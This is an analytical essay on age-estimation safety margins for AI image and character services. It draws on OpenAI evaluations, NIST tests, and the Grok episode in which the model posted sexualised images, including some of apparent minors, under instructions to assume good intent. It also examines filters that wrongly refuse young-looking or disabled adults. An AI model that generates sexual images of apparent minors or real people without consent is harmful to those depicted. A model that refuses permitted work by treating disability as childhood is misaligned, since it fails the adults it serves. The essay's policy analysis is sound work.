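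The test also had no dates of birth to check ages against. The grader's result was a consensus of ten automated judgements. If the grader and the filters both classify a depicted 17-year-old as an adult, the picture counts as acceptable and the mistake doesn't appear in the results.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) breaks the results down by subject. In the sexual category, forbidden images got through for 0.52% of prompts with one of the two new models and 1.04% with the other, compared with 2.07% for Images 2.0. These percentages are consistent with one, two and four failures in 193 prompts. OpenAI notes that none of the differences was statistically significant, so they are weak evidence of improvement.

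The sexual category does not separate minors from adults, and neither 2026 card reports how accurately the filters tell them apart. OpenAI says it runs "multiple evaluation stacks for higher-risk categories around minors" but gives no results. The cards also do not show how often the filters refuse an acceptable picture of a young-looking adult, because every test prompt was an attempt to get a forbidden image. An outsider could work out both kinds of error from the 2024 counts, at least for people of unspecified ages, but not from the 2026 counts.

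OpenAI may have good reasons to keep some of this private, since details of what a filter misses could help people evade it. But publishing error rates by age group would probably give them little help, and it would let others judge whether the filter works where it is most needed.

### Testing software on people who do not exist

Testers can check the software's answer about a photograph of a real person against that person's date of birth, but a generated person has no date of birth. In its 2024 test, OpenAI put animated, cartoon and sketched figures in the fictitious group but did not say whether any of the "realistic" people were generated, so the results may not apply to photorealistic invented people.

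The natural substitute is a panel of viewers. If individual estimates have a standard deviation of 3.5 years, as in the earlier examples, the average of five viewers will typically be about 1.6 years off the average of a very large panel. With 25 viewers, that falls to 0.7 years. A tester could then measure how far above or below the panel's average the software's estimates fall.

For invented people, the software has to predict viewers' shared impression of age, which is close to what English and Canadian courts look at. It can still fail badly, because generators may render skin and lighting differently from a camera, and a program trained on photographs could treat those differences as signs of age. Tests on real faces would not reveal this problem.

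Panels can also disagree with each other. Viewers in one country might see a character as 19 while viewers in another see the same character as 16, and averaging their estimates would hide the disagreement. A worldwide service would need to know about it, because local juries will judge by their own impressions.

### Which errors a margin can absorb

A safety margin allows for random error, but it works against adults who consistently look younger than they are. If the doctors' estimates had a standard deviation of 3.5 years, the 69% result implies that the ten women looked about 16 on average. The doctors would then have refused them 91% of the time at a challenge age of 21, and over 99% at 25. Under any realistic margin, these women would need a second check to pass.

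Software that consistently overestimates or underestimates a group's age effectively gives that group a different challenge age. OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that age-prediction software may systematically underestimate the age of people from certain racial groups. If a program makes a group look two years too young, a challenge age of 25 works like 27 for that group. If it makes a group look two years too old, the challenge age works like 23, and about 4% of the group's 17-year-olds pass instead of 1%. Raising the challenge age for everybody would restore the protection for those 17-year-olds, but it would also make it harder for adults whose ages the software already underestimates to pass.

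A service needs a wider safety margin when it does not know how large its age-estimation errors are. If it knows that the standard deviation of its estimates is 4.5 years, it needs a challenge age of about 27.5 to let through only 1% of 17-year-olds. If it knows only that the standard deviation is either 3 or 6 years, with equal probability, the average is still 4.5, but the service needs a challenge age of about 29.3 to keep the expected rate at 1%. Testing on subjects near 18 would show which value is correct. If it were 3, the service could lower its challenge age to 24 and still pass no more than 1% of 17-year-olds.

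## What does a margin protect when the person shown is invented?

A shop customer who looks 20 can show a passport to buy wine, but an invented woman who looks 20 has no date of birth to prove. If a service refuses sexual content about her because she looks under 25, there is no better evidence of her age that could overturn the refusal.

For invented people, the margin becomes an age limit. A service with a challenge age of 25 refuses every character who looks between 18 and 24, just as it would with a minimum age of 25.

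The user of an AI service has one advantage over the shop customer, who cannot choose to look 30. The user can ask for an older character, and loses little when any adult would suit the purpose. A novelist writing about two first-year university students loses more, because their age is part of the story.

A cashier who sells wine to a 17-year-old has made a mistake about the buyer's date of birth. An invented person has no date of birth, so it isn't obvious what the service could be mistaken about.

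### What counts as an error?

One possible answer is that an invented character is whatever age her creator states. A character whose profile gives her age as 19 is then 19, however young she looks, and a service that refuses her because of her face is always wrong to do so. A margin still has one use, because image generators do not draw exactly the age requested. Suppose the apparent ages of the pictures scatter around the requested age with a standard deviation of 3 years. If users ask for a 20-year-old, a quarter of the pictures will look under 18, and if they ask for a 25-year-old, only 1% will. A higher minimum for the requested age would allow for this error. The weakness of this account is that users can state any age they like.

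Another answer is that a character is as old as most viewers would think. An error is then the difference between one moderator's or program's estimate and the average of a large panel. Under this definition, an invented character can't be an adult who merely looks young. The sixteen endocrinologists were wrong about the ten women because the women had dates of birth, but no such fact could prove most viewers wrong if they took an invented woman for 16.

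The margin can also be smaller when the age estimate is more precise. With the usual standard deviation of 3.5 years, a service that relies on one viewer's estimate needs a challenge age of about 25 to pass only 1% of characters whose panel average is 17. If it averages the estimates of 25 viewers, 18.6 is enough, so most of a seven-year margin for an invented person is needed only because the service judges quickly, from a single estimate.

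A third answer is that a service's decision is wrong if a court would disagree with it. The same decision about a picture can then be wrong in Canada but not in the United States, because the legal tests differ. Criminal courts also give the defendant the benefit of the doubt, so a picture of a character whom half of viewers see as 17 may well not lead to a conviction. A company that wants to avoid prosecution needs a wider margin than one that only wants to avoid conviction.

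The accounts give different answers for a character whose stated age and appearance conflict.

| What settles the age | Allowing a character stated to be 19 whom most viewers see as 16 | Allowing a character stated to be 16 whom most viewers see as 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Creator's stated age | Correct | Wrongful pass |
| Most viewers | Wrongful pass | Correct |
| A court | Wrongful pass in some countries | Depends partly on whether the court considers the text |

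JanitorAI and ISEKAI ZERO refuse both characters, so they don't have to choose between accounts. That choice is harder to avoid for a service that wants to justify the width of its margin, because the right account depends on which harm the margin is supposed to prevent.

### Real teenagers in uploaded photographs

The case for a margin is strongest when the person shown is real. A service that alters uploaded pictures will receive some of 16- and 17-year-olds who look like adults. These people have a true age, so the same arithmetic applies as in shops, and a wider margin blocks more of their pictures.

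*Class Action Complaint* (Martin, Chalos and colleagues, 2026) describes an alleged case of this kind, on behalf of three young people from Tennessee who are suing xAI, the company behind Grok. It alleges that someone known to one of the plaintiffs used xAI's model to turn photographs of her into sexual images, including her yearbook picture and a photograph from a school event in September 2025. She knew that three of the photographs dated from before she turned 18, which suggests that she was close to 18 at the time. A program could easily estimate such a person's age at 20.

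The strongest reply is that a service shouldn't make sexual images of real people without their consent, whatever their age. xAI's *Reporting non-consensual intimate content* (2026) prohibits sharing such images, including synthetic ones, of any identifiable person. A rule against making them would protect a 17-year-old whether she looked 15 or 25, and it would also protect adults.

A margin adds protection only if the service fails to recognise that a picture shows a real person, or wrongly treats that person as having agreed. Both mistakes are likely enough to make a margin a sensible backup for uploads, since a photograph and a generated portrait can look the same. This reasoning does not support a margin for characters that the service itself creates from a written description.

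The date of the photograph also matters. Michigan Public (2026) reported in July that a woman in her twenties alleges her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 sexual images and videos from one photograph of her at about 11. The American statute covers pictures made from an image of someone as a minor, even if that person has since grown up. Her passport would prove that she is an adult now, but relying on it would wrongly clear the picture. A second check on an upload therefore has to establish when the photograph was taken. A margin above 18 is irrelevant to this case, because an 11-year-old should fail a challenge age of 18.

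### Realistic images and investigators' time

Police could spend time searching for a child who does not exist, because an analyst cannot safely ignore a picture that looks like a photograph. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online, reported a 400% rise in such AI-generated imagery in the first half of 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Chatbot Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026).

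How old the person looks to the analyst matters here, so the viewers' account of error fits best. But the reported rise is in images that the charity already classed as abuse material, whereas a margin adds characters who look 18 or older on average. If viewers' estimates vary as much as in the earlier examples, 39% of viewers see a minor when the average estimate is 19, 13% when it is 22, and 4% when it is 24. Saving analysts' time therefore supports a margin of a few years on realistic images, but only weakly supports one of seven years. It does not support a margin on drawings, since nobody would search for a cartoon character.

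Labels could save some of the same time without refusing anyone, though a label is less useful if someone can remove it. Martin and colleagues list digital watermarks, which mark a picture as AI-generated, among the industry's standard safeguards.

Poor reporting by companies may be a bigger problem than doubtful ages. Lieff Cabraser, a law firm representing the plaintiffs in a lawsuit, says the American reporting centre NCMEC found that law enforcement could not use 90% of xAI's reports because they lacked information about the user. The firm is not a neutral source, but if the figure is right, xAI could help investigators more by completing its reports than by changing any age threshold.

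### Stated ages as a cover

A stated age of "18" does little to distinguish someone who wants a sexual image of an adult from someone who wants one of a minor and knows the rules, because both have good reason to type it. Suppose that 10% of requests for a young-looking character come from people who want a minor. If 80% of those people state an adult age, and 95% of everyone else does, then seeing an adult age lowers the probability that the requester wants a minor only from 10% to 8.6%.

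A character's stated age can also change during a conversation, and a service that checks only the character's profile would miss the change. Martin and colleagues cite a 2025 warning from the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, about an animated companion character in Grok. In the group's brief test, the character described itself as a child in one answer and produced sexual material in the next.

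These are good reasons to ignore a stated age that the picture or conversation contradicts, but they don't justify refusing a character who is stated to be 19 and looks 19. That refusal depends on the further claim that people who want images of minors will settle for characters who look barely adult, and that a service should deny them even those. On the viewers' account, the service refuses because of what the user may privately want, since allowing the character would involve no mistake about her. The same request could come from a 20-year-old writing about people her own age.

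### Do such images encourage abuse?

A spokesperson for NCMEC told the journalist Ashley Belanger that the harm is real whether an image is real or computer-generated. Belanger also reports, in *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"*, the Internet Watch Foundation's finding that dark-web forum users were promoting abuse material they said Grok had made. This is evidence of demand, but it does not show whether the pictures make users more likely to abuse a child, less likely, or neither. The US Supreme Court considered the link between such pictures and abuse too indirect in 2002, and the Home Office conceded in 2026 that the evidence was limited.

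The strongest reply is that a wholly invented image harms no identifiable child. The plaintiff whose yearbook picture was turned into a sexual image has to live with knowing that people she meets may have seen it. No one is in that position when the character was made up from words. Supporters of a ban answer that the harm comes later and falls on other children, which is possible but much harder to prove.

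Someone who is unsure about this harm should usually want a narrower margin, and may want none. Suppose a person thinks wrongly passing a real minor is 100 times as bad as wrongly refusing an adult, but sees only a 5% chance that passing an invented minor does comparable harm. Under the earlier rule, *k* falls from 100 to 5. If characters of every apparent age are equally common, the best challenge age falls from 26.2 to 21.4. At a 1% chance, *k* is 1 and the best challenge age is 18, which leaves no margin. The service would still refuse characters who probably look like minors.

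To justify a margin, the claim about encouragement must also hold for characters whom most viewers see as adults. The evidence for that is even weaker than the evidence for the claim as it applies to a ban on images of apparent minors.

### Grok's instructions gave users the benefit of the doubt

xAI chose the opposite of a clearly-adult standard. On 6 November 2025, according to Martin and colleagues, it published instructions for its Grok 4 model that told it to assume good intent. One example was that "'teenage' or 'girl' does not necessarily imply underage". xAI's published safety text also banned child sexual abuse material, including fictional depictions.

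The sentence is true, since people call grown women girls and 19-year-olds are teenagers. But JanitorAI treats the word "teenager" as contradicting an adult age. Grok was supposed to look for further evidence before drawing that conclusion, which gave the request the benefit of the doubt.

xAI's safety framework of 31 December 2025 describes its most basic safeguard as declining requests that show "clear intent" to commit seriously harmful crimes (xAI, 2025). If "clear" means 90% certain, the cost rule gives a *k* of one-ninth, so refusing to depict an adult would be nine times as bad as depicting a minor. xAI would surely reject that weighting, and much of the framework is about weapons, but the weighting follows when a model applies the standard to a doubtful age.

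Elon Musk announced on Christmas Eve that Grok could now edit images and video, according to *There's One Easy Solution to the A.I. Porn Problem* (Pfefferkorn, 2026). Users of X, xAI's social network, began asking Grok's public account to undress people in photographs or put them in bikinis, and the account posted the results publicly. On 28 December it posted a sexualised image of two girls, whose ages Grok later estimated at 12 to 16. *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (Ars Technica, 2026) reports that Grok wrote its much-quoted apology at a user's request and that the apology did not come from the company.

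After Musk shared a generated picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December, Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days to 8 January, 14 times as many as in the previous nine, as Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, for The New York Times. They made one of the main counts of what those images showed, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British campaign group, made another. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports a third, by the French non-profit AI Forensics.

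| Who counted | What they examined | Sexualised or revealing images | Images of apparent minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | 525,000 images from 1–7 January, using two AI models and some manual checks | At least 41% sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million in all | No figure |
| CCDH | Random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January | 65% sexualised, or about 3 million in all | 101 sexualised images, or about 23,000 in all |
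| AI Forensics | 50,000 posts mentioning Grok, and images it made, from 25 December to 1 January | 53% showed people in "minimal attire" | 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger |

The estimate of 23,000 rests on 101 pictures, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. (Martin and colleagues give the CCDH sample as 200,000, but both Conger and colleagues and The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* give 20,000.)

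AI Forensics' 2% and CCDH's share of about 0.5% measure different things. AI Forensics included people who looked exactly 18, who would be adults, and did not limit its figure to sexualised images. It also used Google's Gemini model to judge age from appearance. Both groups had to decide how to classify people who might be 17 or 19, the problem a margin is meant to handle, and a different cutoff would have changed their totals.

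### How X and the regulators responded

X's first official response blamed users and warned them of suspensions and legal consequences, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). On 8 January X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users. The following week it announced that the account would no longer make images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that these limits did not apply to Grok's separate app or website. CCDH found that 29% of the images of children in its sample were still online on 15 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

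Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. The European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January and by 14 October had gathered its evidence but not decided whether X had broken the law. It has been examining how X assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users could report it and how moderators decided on those reports. Ofcom might rule on those points without mentioning the line about the word "girl".

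xAI kept its general approach. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), from April, describes training the model to refuse requests with "clear intent" to break the law, without refusing too many sensitive or controversial ones.

### Did the wording cause the failure?

The wording was probably not the main cause. xAI had published it about seven weeks before the editing feature launched, and the surge followed the feature and Musk's post.

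Many of the images were also edits of real people's photographs. The Guardian reported that a researcher at Trinity College Dublin collected about 500 posts, and nearly three-quarters were requests for non-consensual images of real women or minors. The sample was small. CCDH's count was much larger, but it cannot confirm that share because, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, CCDH did not analyse the original photographs or prompts. When a user edits a photograph, it already shows how old the person looks, so the user does not need to type "girl".

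Children appeared in 101 of the 12,995 sexualised images in CCDH's sample, or 0.8%. A perfect age rule would have covered only those 101 images, whereas a rule against sexualising real people without their consent would have covered the edited photographs of both adults and children.

One can reasonably argue that the wording made things worse. A copy of the instructions that the user pre63 posted online, in *Safety Instructions*, also states that Grok can edit images. If the copy is accurate, the model that received the line about "girl" may also have handled requests for edits. Alex Georges, an AI safety researcher, told Belanger that "clear intent" gives a chatbot nothing to act on. He added that even a harmless request can produce an unacceptable picture of a child, because training images may link ordinary words with young subjects. A check on the finished picture might catch that, but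 a rule about the user's intent would not. Georges runs a company that sells such safeguards, and he acknowledged that he did not know exactly how xAI's checks worked.

Martin and colleagues go further and argue that a model able to make sexual images of adults cannot be prevented from making them of minors, so the only safe policy is to ban both. They are right if "prevented" means a failure rate of zero, which no margin can achieve, however wide. But filters do help, since OpenAI's 2024 classifier flagged nearly all the images of realistic children in its test, so the claim is too strong if it means otherwise.

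The wording may have mattered more for invented people, because a written description could be all the model had to judge. Martin and colleagues cite a researcher who reviewed 800 archived links to images and videos from Grok's image generator and thought just under 10% appeared to contain child sexual abuse material. The archived links are not a random sample, and the figure does not separate invented people from edited photographs. xAI could test the wording directly by giving the model non-sexual descriptions of characters, with and without the line, and comparing the ages it infers.

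### Do strict rules send users to models without filters?

A user refused by one service can look for another without a filter, and such tools existed well before Grok's editing feature. At its peak in 2023, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people, according to Conger and colleagues. Grok's account posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The comparison is rough because a video takes more work than a picture, but it suggests that most of Grok's users had not gone to much trouble to find a specialised tool, and that ease of use matters a great deal.

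The number of images also fell significantly after X limited the feature to paying users. This supports the view that small obstacles deter people, although some users may have moved to Grok's own app, where their requests were private and the new limits did not apply.

Restrictions on one product can also miss others that run on the same model. Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that the person accused of making the images of the Tennessee plaintiffs had used an unnamed app, rather than Grok or X, and that the app allegedly relied on xAI's model. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh argues that the problem of non-consensual sexual images on X goes well beyond Grok.

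All of this evidence concerns pictures of real people, and users who want invented characters may behave differently. A wider margin probably increases the risk that these users will move to an unfiltered model. For example, a challenge age of 25 gives a user who wants a character who looks 22 a reason to leave, while a challenge age of 21 does not. An unfiltered model would accept that request, as well as one for a character who looks 15. It is unclear how many users would leave, and there may be few if most are content to make the character a few years older.

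## Which adults are wrongly refused?

Most of the adults a service refuses because of a margin are in their late teens or early twenties, and they will pass once they are older. A smaller number are 30, 40 or 50 but look young, and the service may keep refusing them for decades.

### Young adults, and older adults who look young

More accurate software refuses more young adults, because a correct estimate puts everyone aged 18 to 24 below a challenge age of 25. A newer program from Idemia, which Hanaoka and colleagues had added by August 2025, refused 90% of 20-year-olds, compared with at most 83% in NIST's first test. It would refuse 97% at a challenge age of 28.

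It is harder to say how many older adults look far younger than they are. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial* (2025) gives some evidence from a trial of age-checking products in Australia. With a threshold of 16, six companies' systems judged people aged 21 or over to be under 16, an error of at least five years, in 1.4% of 1,321 tests. The true rate across the market may be higher, because this figure leaves out two companies whose systems did badly. The figure also doesn't distinguish adults misjudged because of one unlucky photograph from those the software would misjudge every time.

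Some people look persistently young. In *Why Some Women Look Young for Their Age*, an average of 71 people judged each twin's age from photographs of Danish women aged 59 to 81. Some sisters looked considerably different in age. With so many judges, individual mistakes mostly cancel out, so the differences were probably in the faces. The differences were more striking between non-identical twins, which suggests that genes play a part. But the study doesn't show how many women of 30 look 17.

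A retry rarely helps these people. Noah Kalina's self-portraits show why, although programs usually overestimated his age. By August 2025, Hanaoka and colleagues had run 33 programs on the pictures. One program's estimates were off by an average of 10.8 years but changed by an average of only 0.95 years from one day to the next.

Suppose that a program estimates a 35-year-old woman's age as 19 on average, with a standard deviation of 2 years between photographs. At a challenge age of 25, she has about a 1% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. A 22-year-old has an 89% chance if the program's errors about her are purely random and she has a 20% chance on each attempt. Unlimited retries would therefore help the young adult, who will soon pass anyway, much more than the older woman. If only 1% of 17-year-olds pass on a single attempt, retries would also let through about 10% of those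 who each tried ten times.

### Conditions that affect height or facial appearance

*Turner syndrome* is a genetic condition in which a girl is missing all or part of one X chromosome. *How Does Turner Syndrome Affect Quality of Life?* reports that it affects about 1 in 2,500 girls at birth. Without treatment, their average adult height is 143 cm, about 20 cm shorter than other women, according to *Tactile Sensitivity of Women with Turner Syndrome*. In *Illegitimate bodies?*, the anthropologist Diasio (2023) explains that the condition also often delays or prevents puberty.

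A country with 25 million women would have about 10,000 with Turner syndrome if they lived as long as other women. Far fewer may look like minors, because the effects vary widely and many girls since the 1990s have received growth and sex hormones, which change how they develop.

*Growth hormone deficiency* can affect the face more directly. *Craniofacial morphology and dental maturity in children with reduced somatic growth* reports that children with the condition have small faces for their age, with a childlike convex shape. Most of what is known about untreated adults comes from the Brazilian state of Sergipe, where many people have an inherited form. *The state of Sergipe contribution to GH research* describes them as short but normally proportioned, with doll-like faces, high voices and wrinkled skin.

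A program might underestimate the person's age if it relied mainly on the shape of such a face, or overestimate it if it relied mainly on the skin. Human moderators could disagree for the same reason.

Adults can be short without having a childlike face. Achondroplasia, the most common form of dwarfism, mainly shortens the arms and legs, and adults who have it go grey, develop wrinkles and grow beards like anyone else. Software that analyzes only faces isn't affected by their height, but a moderator or software that assesses the whole picture may misclassify them as children because they are short. Height alone is poor evidence that someone is a child, since an untreated woman with Turner syndrome may be about as tall as an average 11-year-old girl.

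### Differences by sex and region of birth

NIST's immigration-office photographs come with each person's country of birth, which Hanaoka and colleagues use as a rough stand-in for ethnicity. They group the countries into six regions and leave out those with a long history of immigration from other continents, such as Britain, France and the United States.

In the April 2025 slides *FATE*, Hanaoka reports that the mean absolute error for people aged 14 to 30 was lowest for men born in Eastern Europe, at 1.8 years, and highest for women born in East Africa, at 3.3 years. Errors were generally larger for women than for men.

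A larger mean absolute error does not always mean more refusals, because it ignores whether the age estimates are too high or too low. The table, calculated from NIST's pass rates, shows how often three programs refused 18-year-olds at a challenge age of 25. The figures for people born in Africa could be off by up to about five percentage points.

| 18-year-olds | Czech Technical University, first program | Cognitec | Daon |
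|---|---|---|---|
| Women born in East Africa | 50% | 89% | 82% |
| Women born in West Africa | 63% | 86% | 73% |
| Women born in East Asia | 87% | 97% | 89% |
| Women born in Eastern Europe | 95% | 98% | 96% |
| Men born in East Africa | 75% | 96% | 69% |
| Men born in West Africa | 72% | 95% | 77% |
| Men born in East Asia | 94% | 98% | 81% |
| Men born in Eastern Europe | 94% | nearly 100% | 95% |

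The Czech program refused only half of the 18-year-old women born in East Africa because it often estimated their age at 25 or older. For the same reason, it passed 46% of 17-year-old girls from the region. The university's third program, which corrected this bias, passed only 15% of those girls but refused 86% of the 18-year-old women.

Programs that estimate age less accurately wrongly refuse more 30-year-olds. If errors followed a bell curve centred on the true age, a program with a mean absolute error of 1.8 years would refuse about 1% of 30-year-olds at a challenge age of 25. With an error of 3.3 years, it would refuse about 11%. A program that tends to overestimate a group's age will refuse fewer people in that group.

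Sex makes a similar difference. Most programs in NIST's test wrongly passed girls more often than boys, which suggests that the programs tend to overestimate young women's ages. In May 2026, Entrust's program wrongly refused men about twice as often as women. A service using a single program could therefore protect girls too little and refuse too many young men.

Biometric Update reported in May 2026 that differences between groups were shrinking among the newest programs. Its earlier article *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut* reports that in February a new program from ROC had the lowest errors to that point for people born in West Africa, at 2.9 years for women and 2.5 for men.

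### Skin tone and the Australian trial

Hanaoka and colleagues chose not to sort people by skin tone. The usual measure, the Fitzpatrick scale, divides skin into six types by how it reacts to sunlight. Someone's type is hard to determine from a photograph because lighting and camera settings change how skin looks. Skin tone is also only one of many features that a program might use, along with cheekbones, lips and jaw shape.

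The Australian trial used the Fitzpatrick scale to classify skin types. The mean absolute error in estimated age was 2.55 years for the two lightest types, 2.60 for the middle two and 3.01 for the two darkest. The Age Check Certification Scheme judged these differences acceptable under the four-fifths rule, an American employment standard that it interpreted as allowing an error up to 25% above the average. The error for the two darkest types was 11% above the average of the three groups, but 18% above the error for the two lightest.

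The rule compares only average errors, so it is a weak test of whether a margin treats adults fairly. Elsewhere in its report, the Scheme says that people with darker skin had more wrongful passes. It also recommends comparing the rate of each kind of mistake by skin tone, which would be a better test.

The Guardian disputed the trial's conclusion about fairness. Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial's statement on bias called into question in data analysis* reports that the newspaper found the software less accurate for people with Indigenous or south-east Asian backgrounds, and that it judged some adults from these groups to be under age. The Scheme had found no statistically significant disadvantage for First Nations people, but it acknowledged that its samples were too small, so it could have missed even a large difference.

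### Groups that nobody seems to have tested

Nobody appears to have published error rates for transgender adults or for adults with growth conditions or facial differences such as scars or a cleft lip. NIST breaks its results down by age, sex, region of birth, picture quality and whether people wear glasses. The Australian trial planned to analyse age, gender and skin tone.

A large test can include these adults without showing how the software treats them. NIST's immigration-office photographs show 802,332 people. If half are women and Turner syndrome is as common among them as at birth, about 160 have the condition, but the records do not show which women they are. If a program refused all 160, its refusal rate for women would rise by at most 0.04 percentage points.

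There is one piece of indirect evidence about transgender adults. The Age Check Certification Scheme found that age estimates varied with gender presentation, so transitioning might raise or lower someone's estimated age, but the finding doesn't show which.

People with facial differences could also be refused because some programs fail to produce any estimate. In NIST's test, most programs almost never failed on people aged 18 to 24, but Jumio's failed on 4.3% of border photographs of this age group. If such failures are more common for people with scars or unusual features, a service that treats "no estimate" as "possibly a minor" would refuse these adults more often.

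A company could measure the refusal rate for adults with growth conditions to within about seven percentage points by testing ordinary, non-sexual pictures of 200 adult volunteers who have such conditions.

### Three examples of refusal

#### A woman who wants to animate her wedding photograph

A 34-year-old woman with a childlike face might upload her wedding photograph and ask for a short video of the dance. Under OpenAI's 2024 rules for Sora, the system would refuse if its classifier labelled her a realistic child. The request is not sexual, and other married couples could get the same kind of video. She could prove that she is an adult with her passport if the service had a way to accept it.

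A service does have good reason to refuse her a sexual edit. If the result counts as a pseudo-photograph in England and most people would think it showed a child, proof of her real age would not remove the legal risk. This reason does not apply to her wedding video.

#### A novelist writing about two adults with dwarfism

A novelist asks for a love scene, without sexual detail, between a 38-year-old carpenter and a 41-year-old teacher who both have dwarfism. The text gives their ages, and everything else about their lives is consistent with those ages. A challenge age of 25 does not affect either character, because both are well above it.

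If the service refuses, it has probably treated words about small bodies as evidence of childhood, and the refusal protects nobody. The rule of judging age by the youngest clue makes this mistake more likely, because one misread detail can outweigh two stated ages, two careers and a plot about middle age. A service can keep the rule and avoid this refusal by not counting height as a clue to age. If the novelist then wants a cover picture, it can show the characters with grey hair and lined faces without changing the story.

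#### A health educator illustrating a growth condition

A health educator wants a picture for a leaflet about Turner syndrome in adults. The picture has to show the condition accurately, so she cannot ask for a woman who looks older or taller. A clothed portrait or a height chart should cause no problem, since neither is sexual. But a filter might refuse a medical illustration of the body because it detects nudity and a person who looks young.

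Google's exception for educational and scientific purposes might cover her request. She could also use a simple labelled diagram or an existing illustration from a medical publisher. Her loss is fairly small if the service offers the diagram, but larger if it blocks every request that names the condition.

### The objection that a refusal treats a disabled adult as a child

A cashier who asks a 20-year-old for a passport is treating them as a possible minor. Few would call this an insult, because it happens to nearly everyone and soon stops. For an adult whose disability makes her look young, it may never stop, and it may repeat what others have told her all her life.

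Diasio shows how this can happen outside AI. Between 2018 and 2020, she and her colleagues met 20 girls and women in France with Turner syndrome, aged 10 to 60. She argues that people expect the body to reach stages such as puberty, the start of a sexual life and motherhood at the right time. A woman whose body does not do this may feel "out of place" and find that others do not fully accept her as an adult.

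One of the women, whom Diasio calls Nadine, was a 55-year-old home care assistant who looked after people at the end of their lives. She often told the researchers, "I was treated like dirt". Her classmates had called her "the dwarf", and her parents did not tell her the name of her condition until she was 24.

Diasio also quotes the writer Beit-Aharon on growing up with the syndrome: "Being a kid defined who I was." She had been proud to compare herself to Peter Pan but could not imagine herself as a woman. Other people saw her as a child, and this had become part of how she saw herself.

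*Aspects of Facial Contrast Decrease with Age* cites evidence that people see those who look older as more autonomous. A filter that classifies a disabled woman as a child because of her face makes the same kind of judgement automatically. When the subject is sex, the refusal also implies that someone with a body like hers cannot be an adult with a sexual life.

This objection is strong against using disability as evidence of childhood, but weaker against a rule based on a picture's overall impression, because the service may be unable to tell an adult with a growth condition from a child. A ban on all sexual pictures, such as Anthropic's, avoids singling out such adults in that context. None of the women's accounts concern AI services, so they show why a refusal might hurt but not how often it does.

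### Is one lost picture a small price?

Defenders of a wide margin can reply that a wrongly refused adult loses one picture, while a wrongly allowed picture may expose a real child to abuse. This argument is persuasive for a single sexual picture. If wrongly allowing a picture is 100 times as bad as wrongly refusing one, a service should refuse whenever the chance that the subject is a minor is above about 1%.

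The calculation treats a hundred refusals of one woman as no worse than one refusal each for a hundred people. The hundredth refusal may hurt her more than the first, because by then she knows that the service will never accept her. If it is five times as bad, a wrongful pass is only 20 times as bad as refusing her, and the threshold rises from 1% to about 5%.

That change narrows the margin slightly, which might help a woman who looks 24 but won't help one who looks 15. If 90% of people who look like her are minors, her chance of being a minor, based on appearance alone, is far above either threshold. No reasonable margin will include her, so she needs the service to consider other evidence of her age.

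The reply is much weaker when the service also closes her account, because the service should be more certain before it bans a user than before it refuses a request. Suppose that losing an account, with all the work saved in it, is 50 times as bad as losing one picture. A wrongful pass is then only twice as bad as a wrongful ban, and the service should be at least 33% sure that the subject is a minor before it bans the user.

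A false accusation can be even worse than a refusal. If software mistakes an adult for a child in a picture of herself, a service that reports suspected abuse material, as OpenAI does, could accuse her of abusing a child who does not exist. Review by trained staff should prevent some of these mistakes, but a reviewer may also think she looks like a child. There seems to be no public count of disabled adults whom services have banned or reported by mistake, so nobody outside the companies can tell how common this is.

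Wrongly allowing a sexual picture of a minor can do grave harm, but wrongly allowing a 17-year-old's dance video usually does much less. A service that applies the same strict age threshold to both will refuse adults like the woman who asked for a wedding video, even though her request creates little risk.

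## What happens to art styles in which adults look young?

Some drawing styles give nearly every adult a childlike face, which is rare among real people in their thirties. Anime, or Japanese animation, often combines large eyes with a small nose and smooth skin. *Chibi*, a Japanese comic style, shrinks the body until the head takes up a third or more of the character's height. In a photograph, these features suggest youth. A service that judges drawings by a threshold meant for human faces may therefore refuse every adult drawn in such a style.

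### Some styles subtract years, and others hide them

A style can affect apparent age in two ways. It can make every character look younger by the same amount, or it can make characters of different ages look alike. A simple formula covers both:

apparent age = c + r × intended age

The intended age is the age the artist had in mind. The number *r* is how many years older a character looks for each year the artist adds to the intended age, and *c* is a constant. In a good photograph of a real person, *r* is about 1 and *c* is about 0.

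The table compares two invented styles. The first makes everyone look ten years younger (*r* = 1, *c* = −10). In the second, adding four years to a character's age makes them look only one year older (*r* = 0.25, *c* = 8), so a 17-year-old looks about 12 and a 40-year-old looks 18. Age estimates have a standard deviation of 3.5 years, as in the earlier examples. Each cell shows the share of characters who pass.

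| Intended age | Photograph, challenge age 25 | First style, 25 | First style, 15 | Second style, 25 | Second style, 20.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1% | nearly 0% | 1% | nearly 0% | 1% |
| 25 | 50% | 0.2% | 50% | 0.1% | 4% |
| 30 | 92% | 8% | 92% | 0.3% | 8% |
| 40 | nearly 100% | 92% | nearly 100% | 2% | 25% |

With a challenge age of 25, the service refuses nearly all young adults in both styles. In the first style, lowering the challenge age to 15 restores exactly the pass rates for photographs. In the second, lowering it barely helps. To keep letting through only 1% of 17-year-olds, the service must refuse three-quarters of 40-year-olds, because the two ages are too hard to tell apart from the drawn faces.

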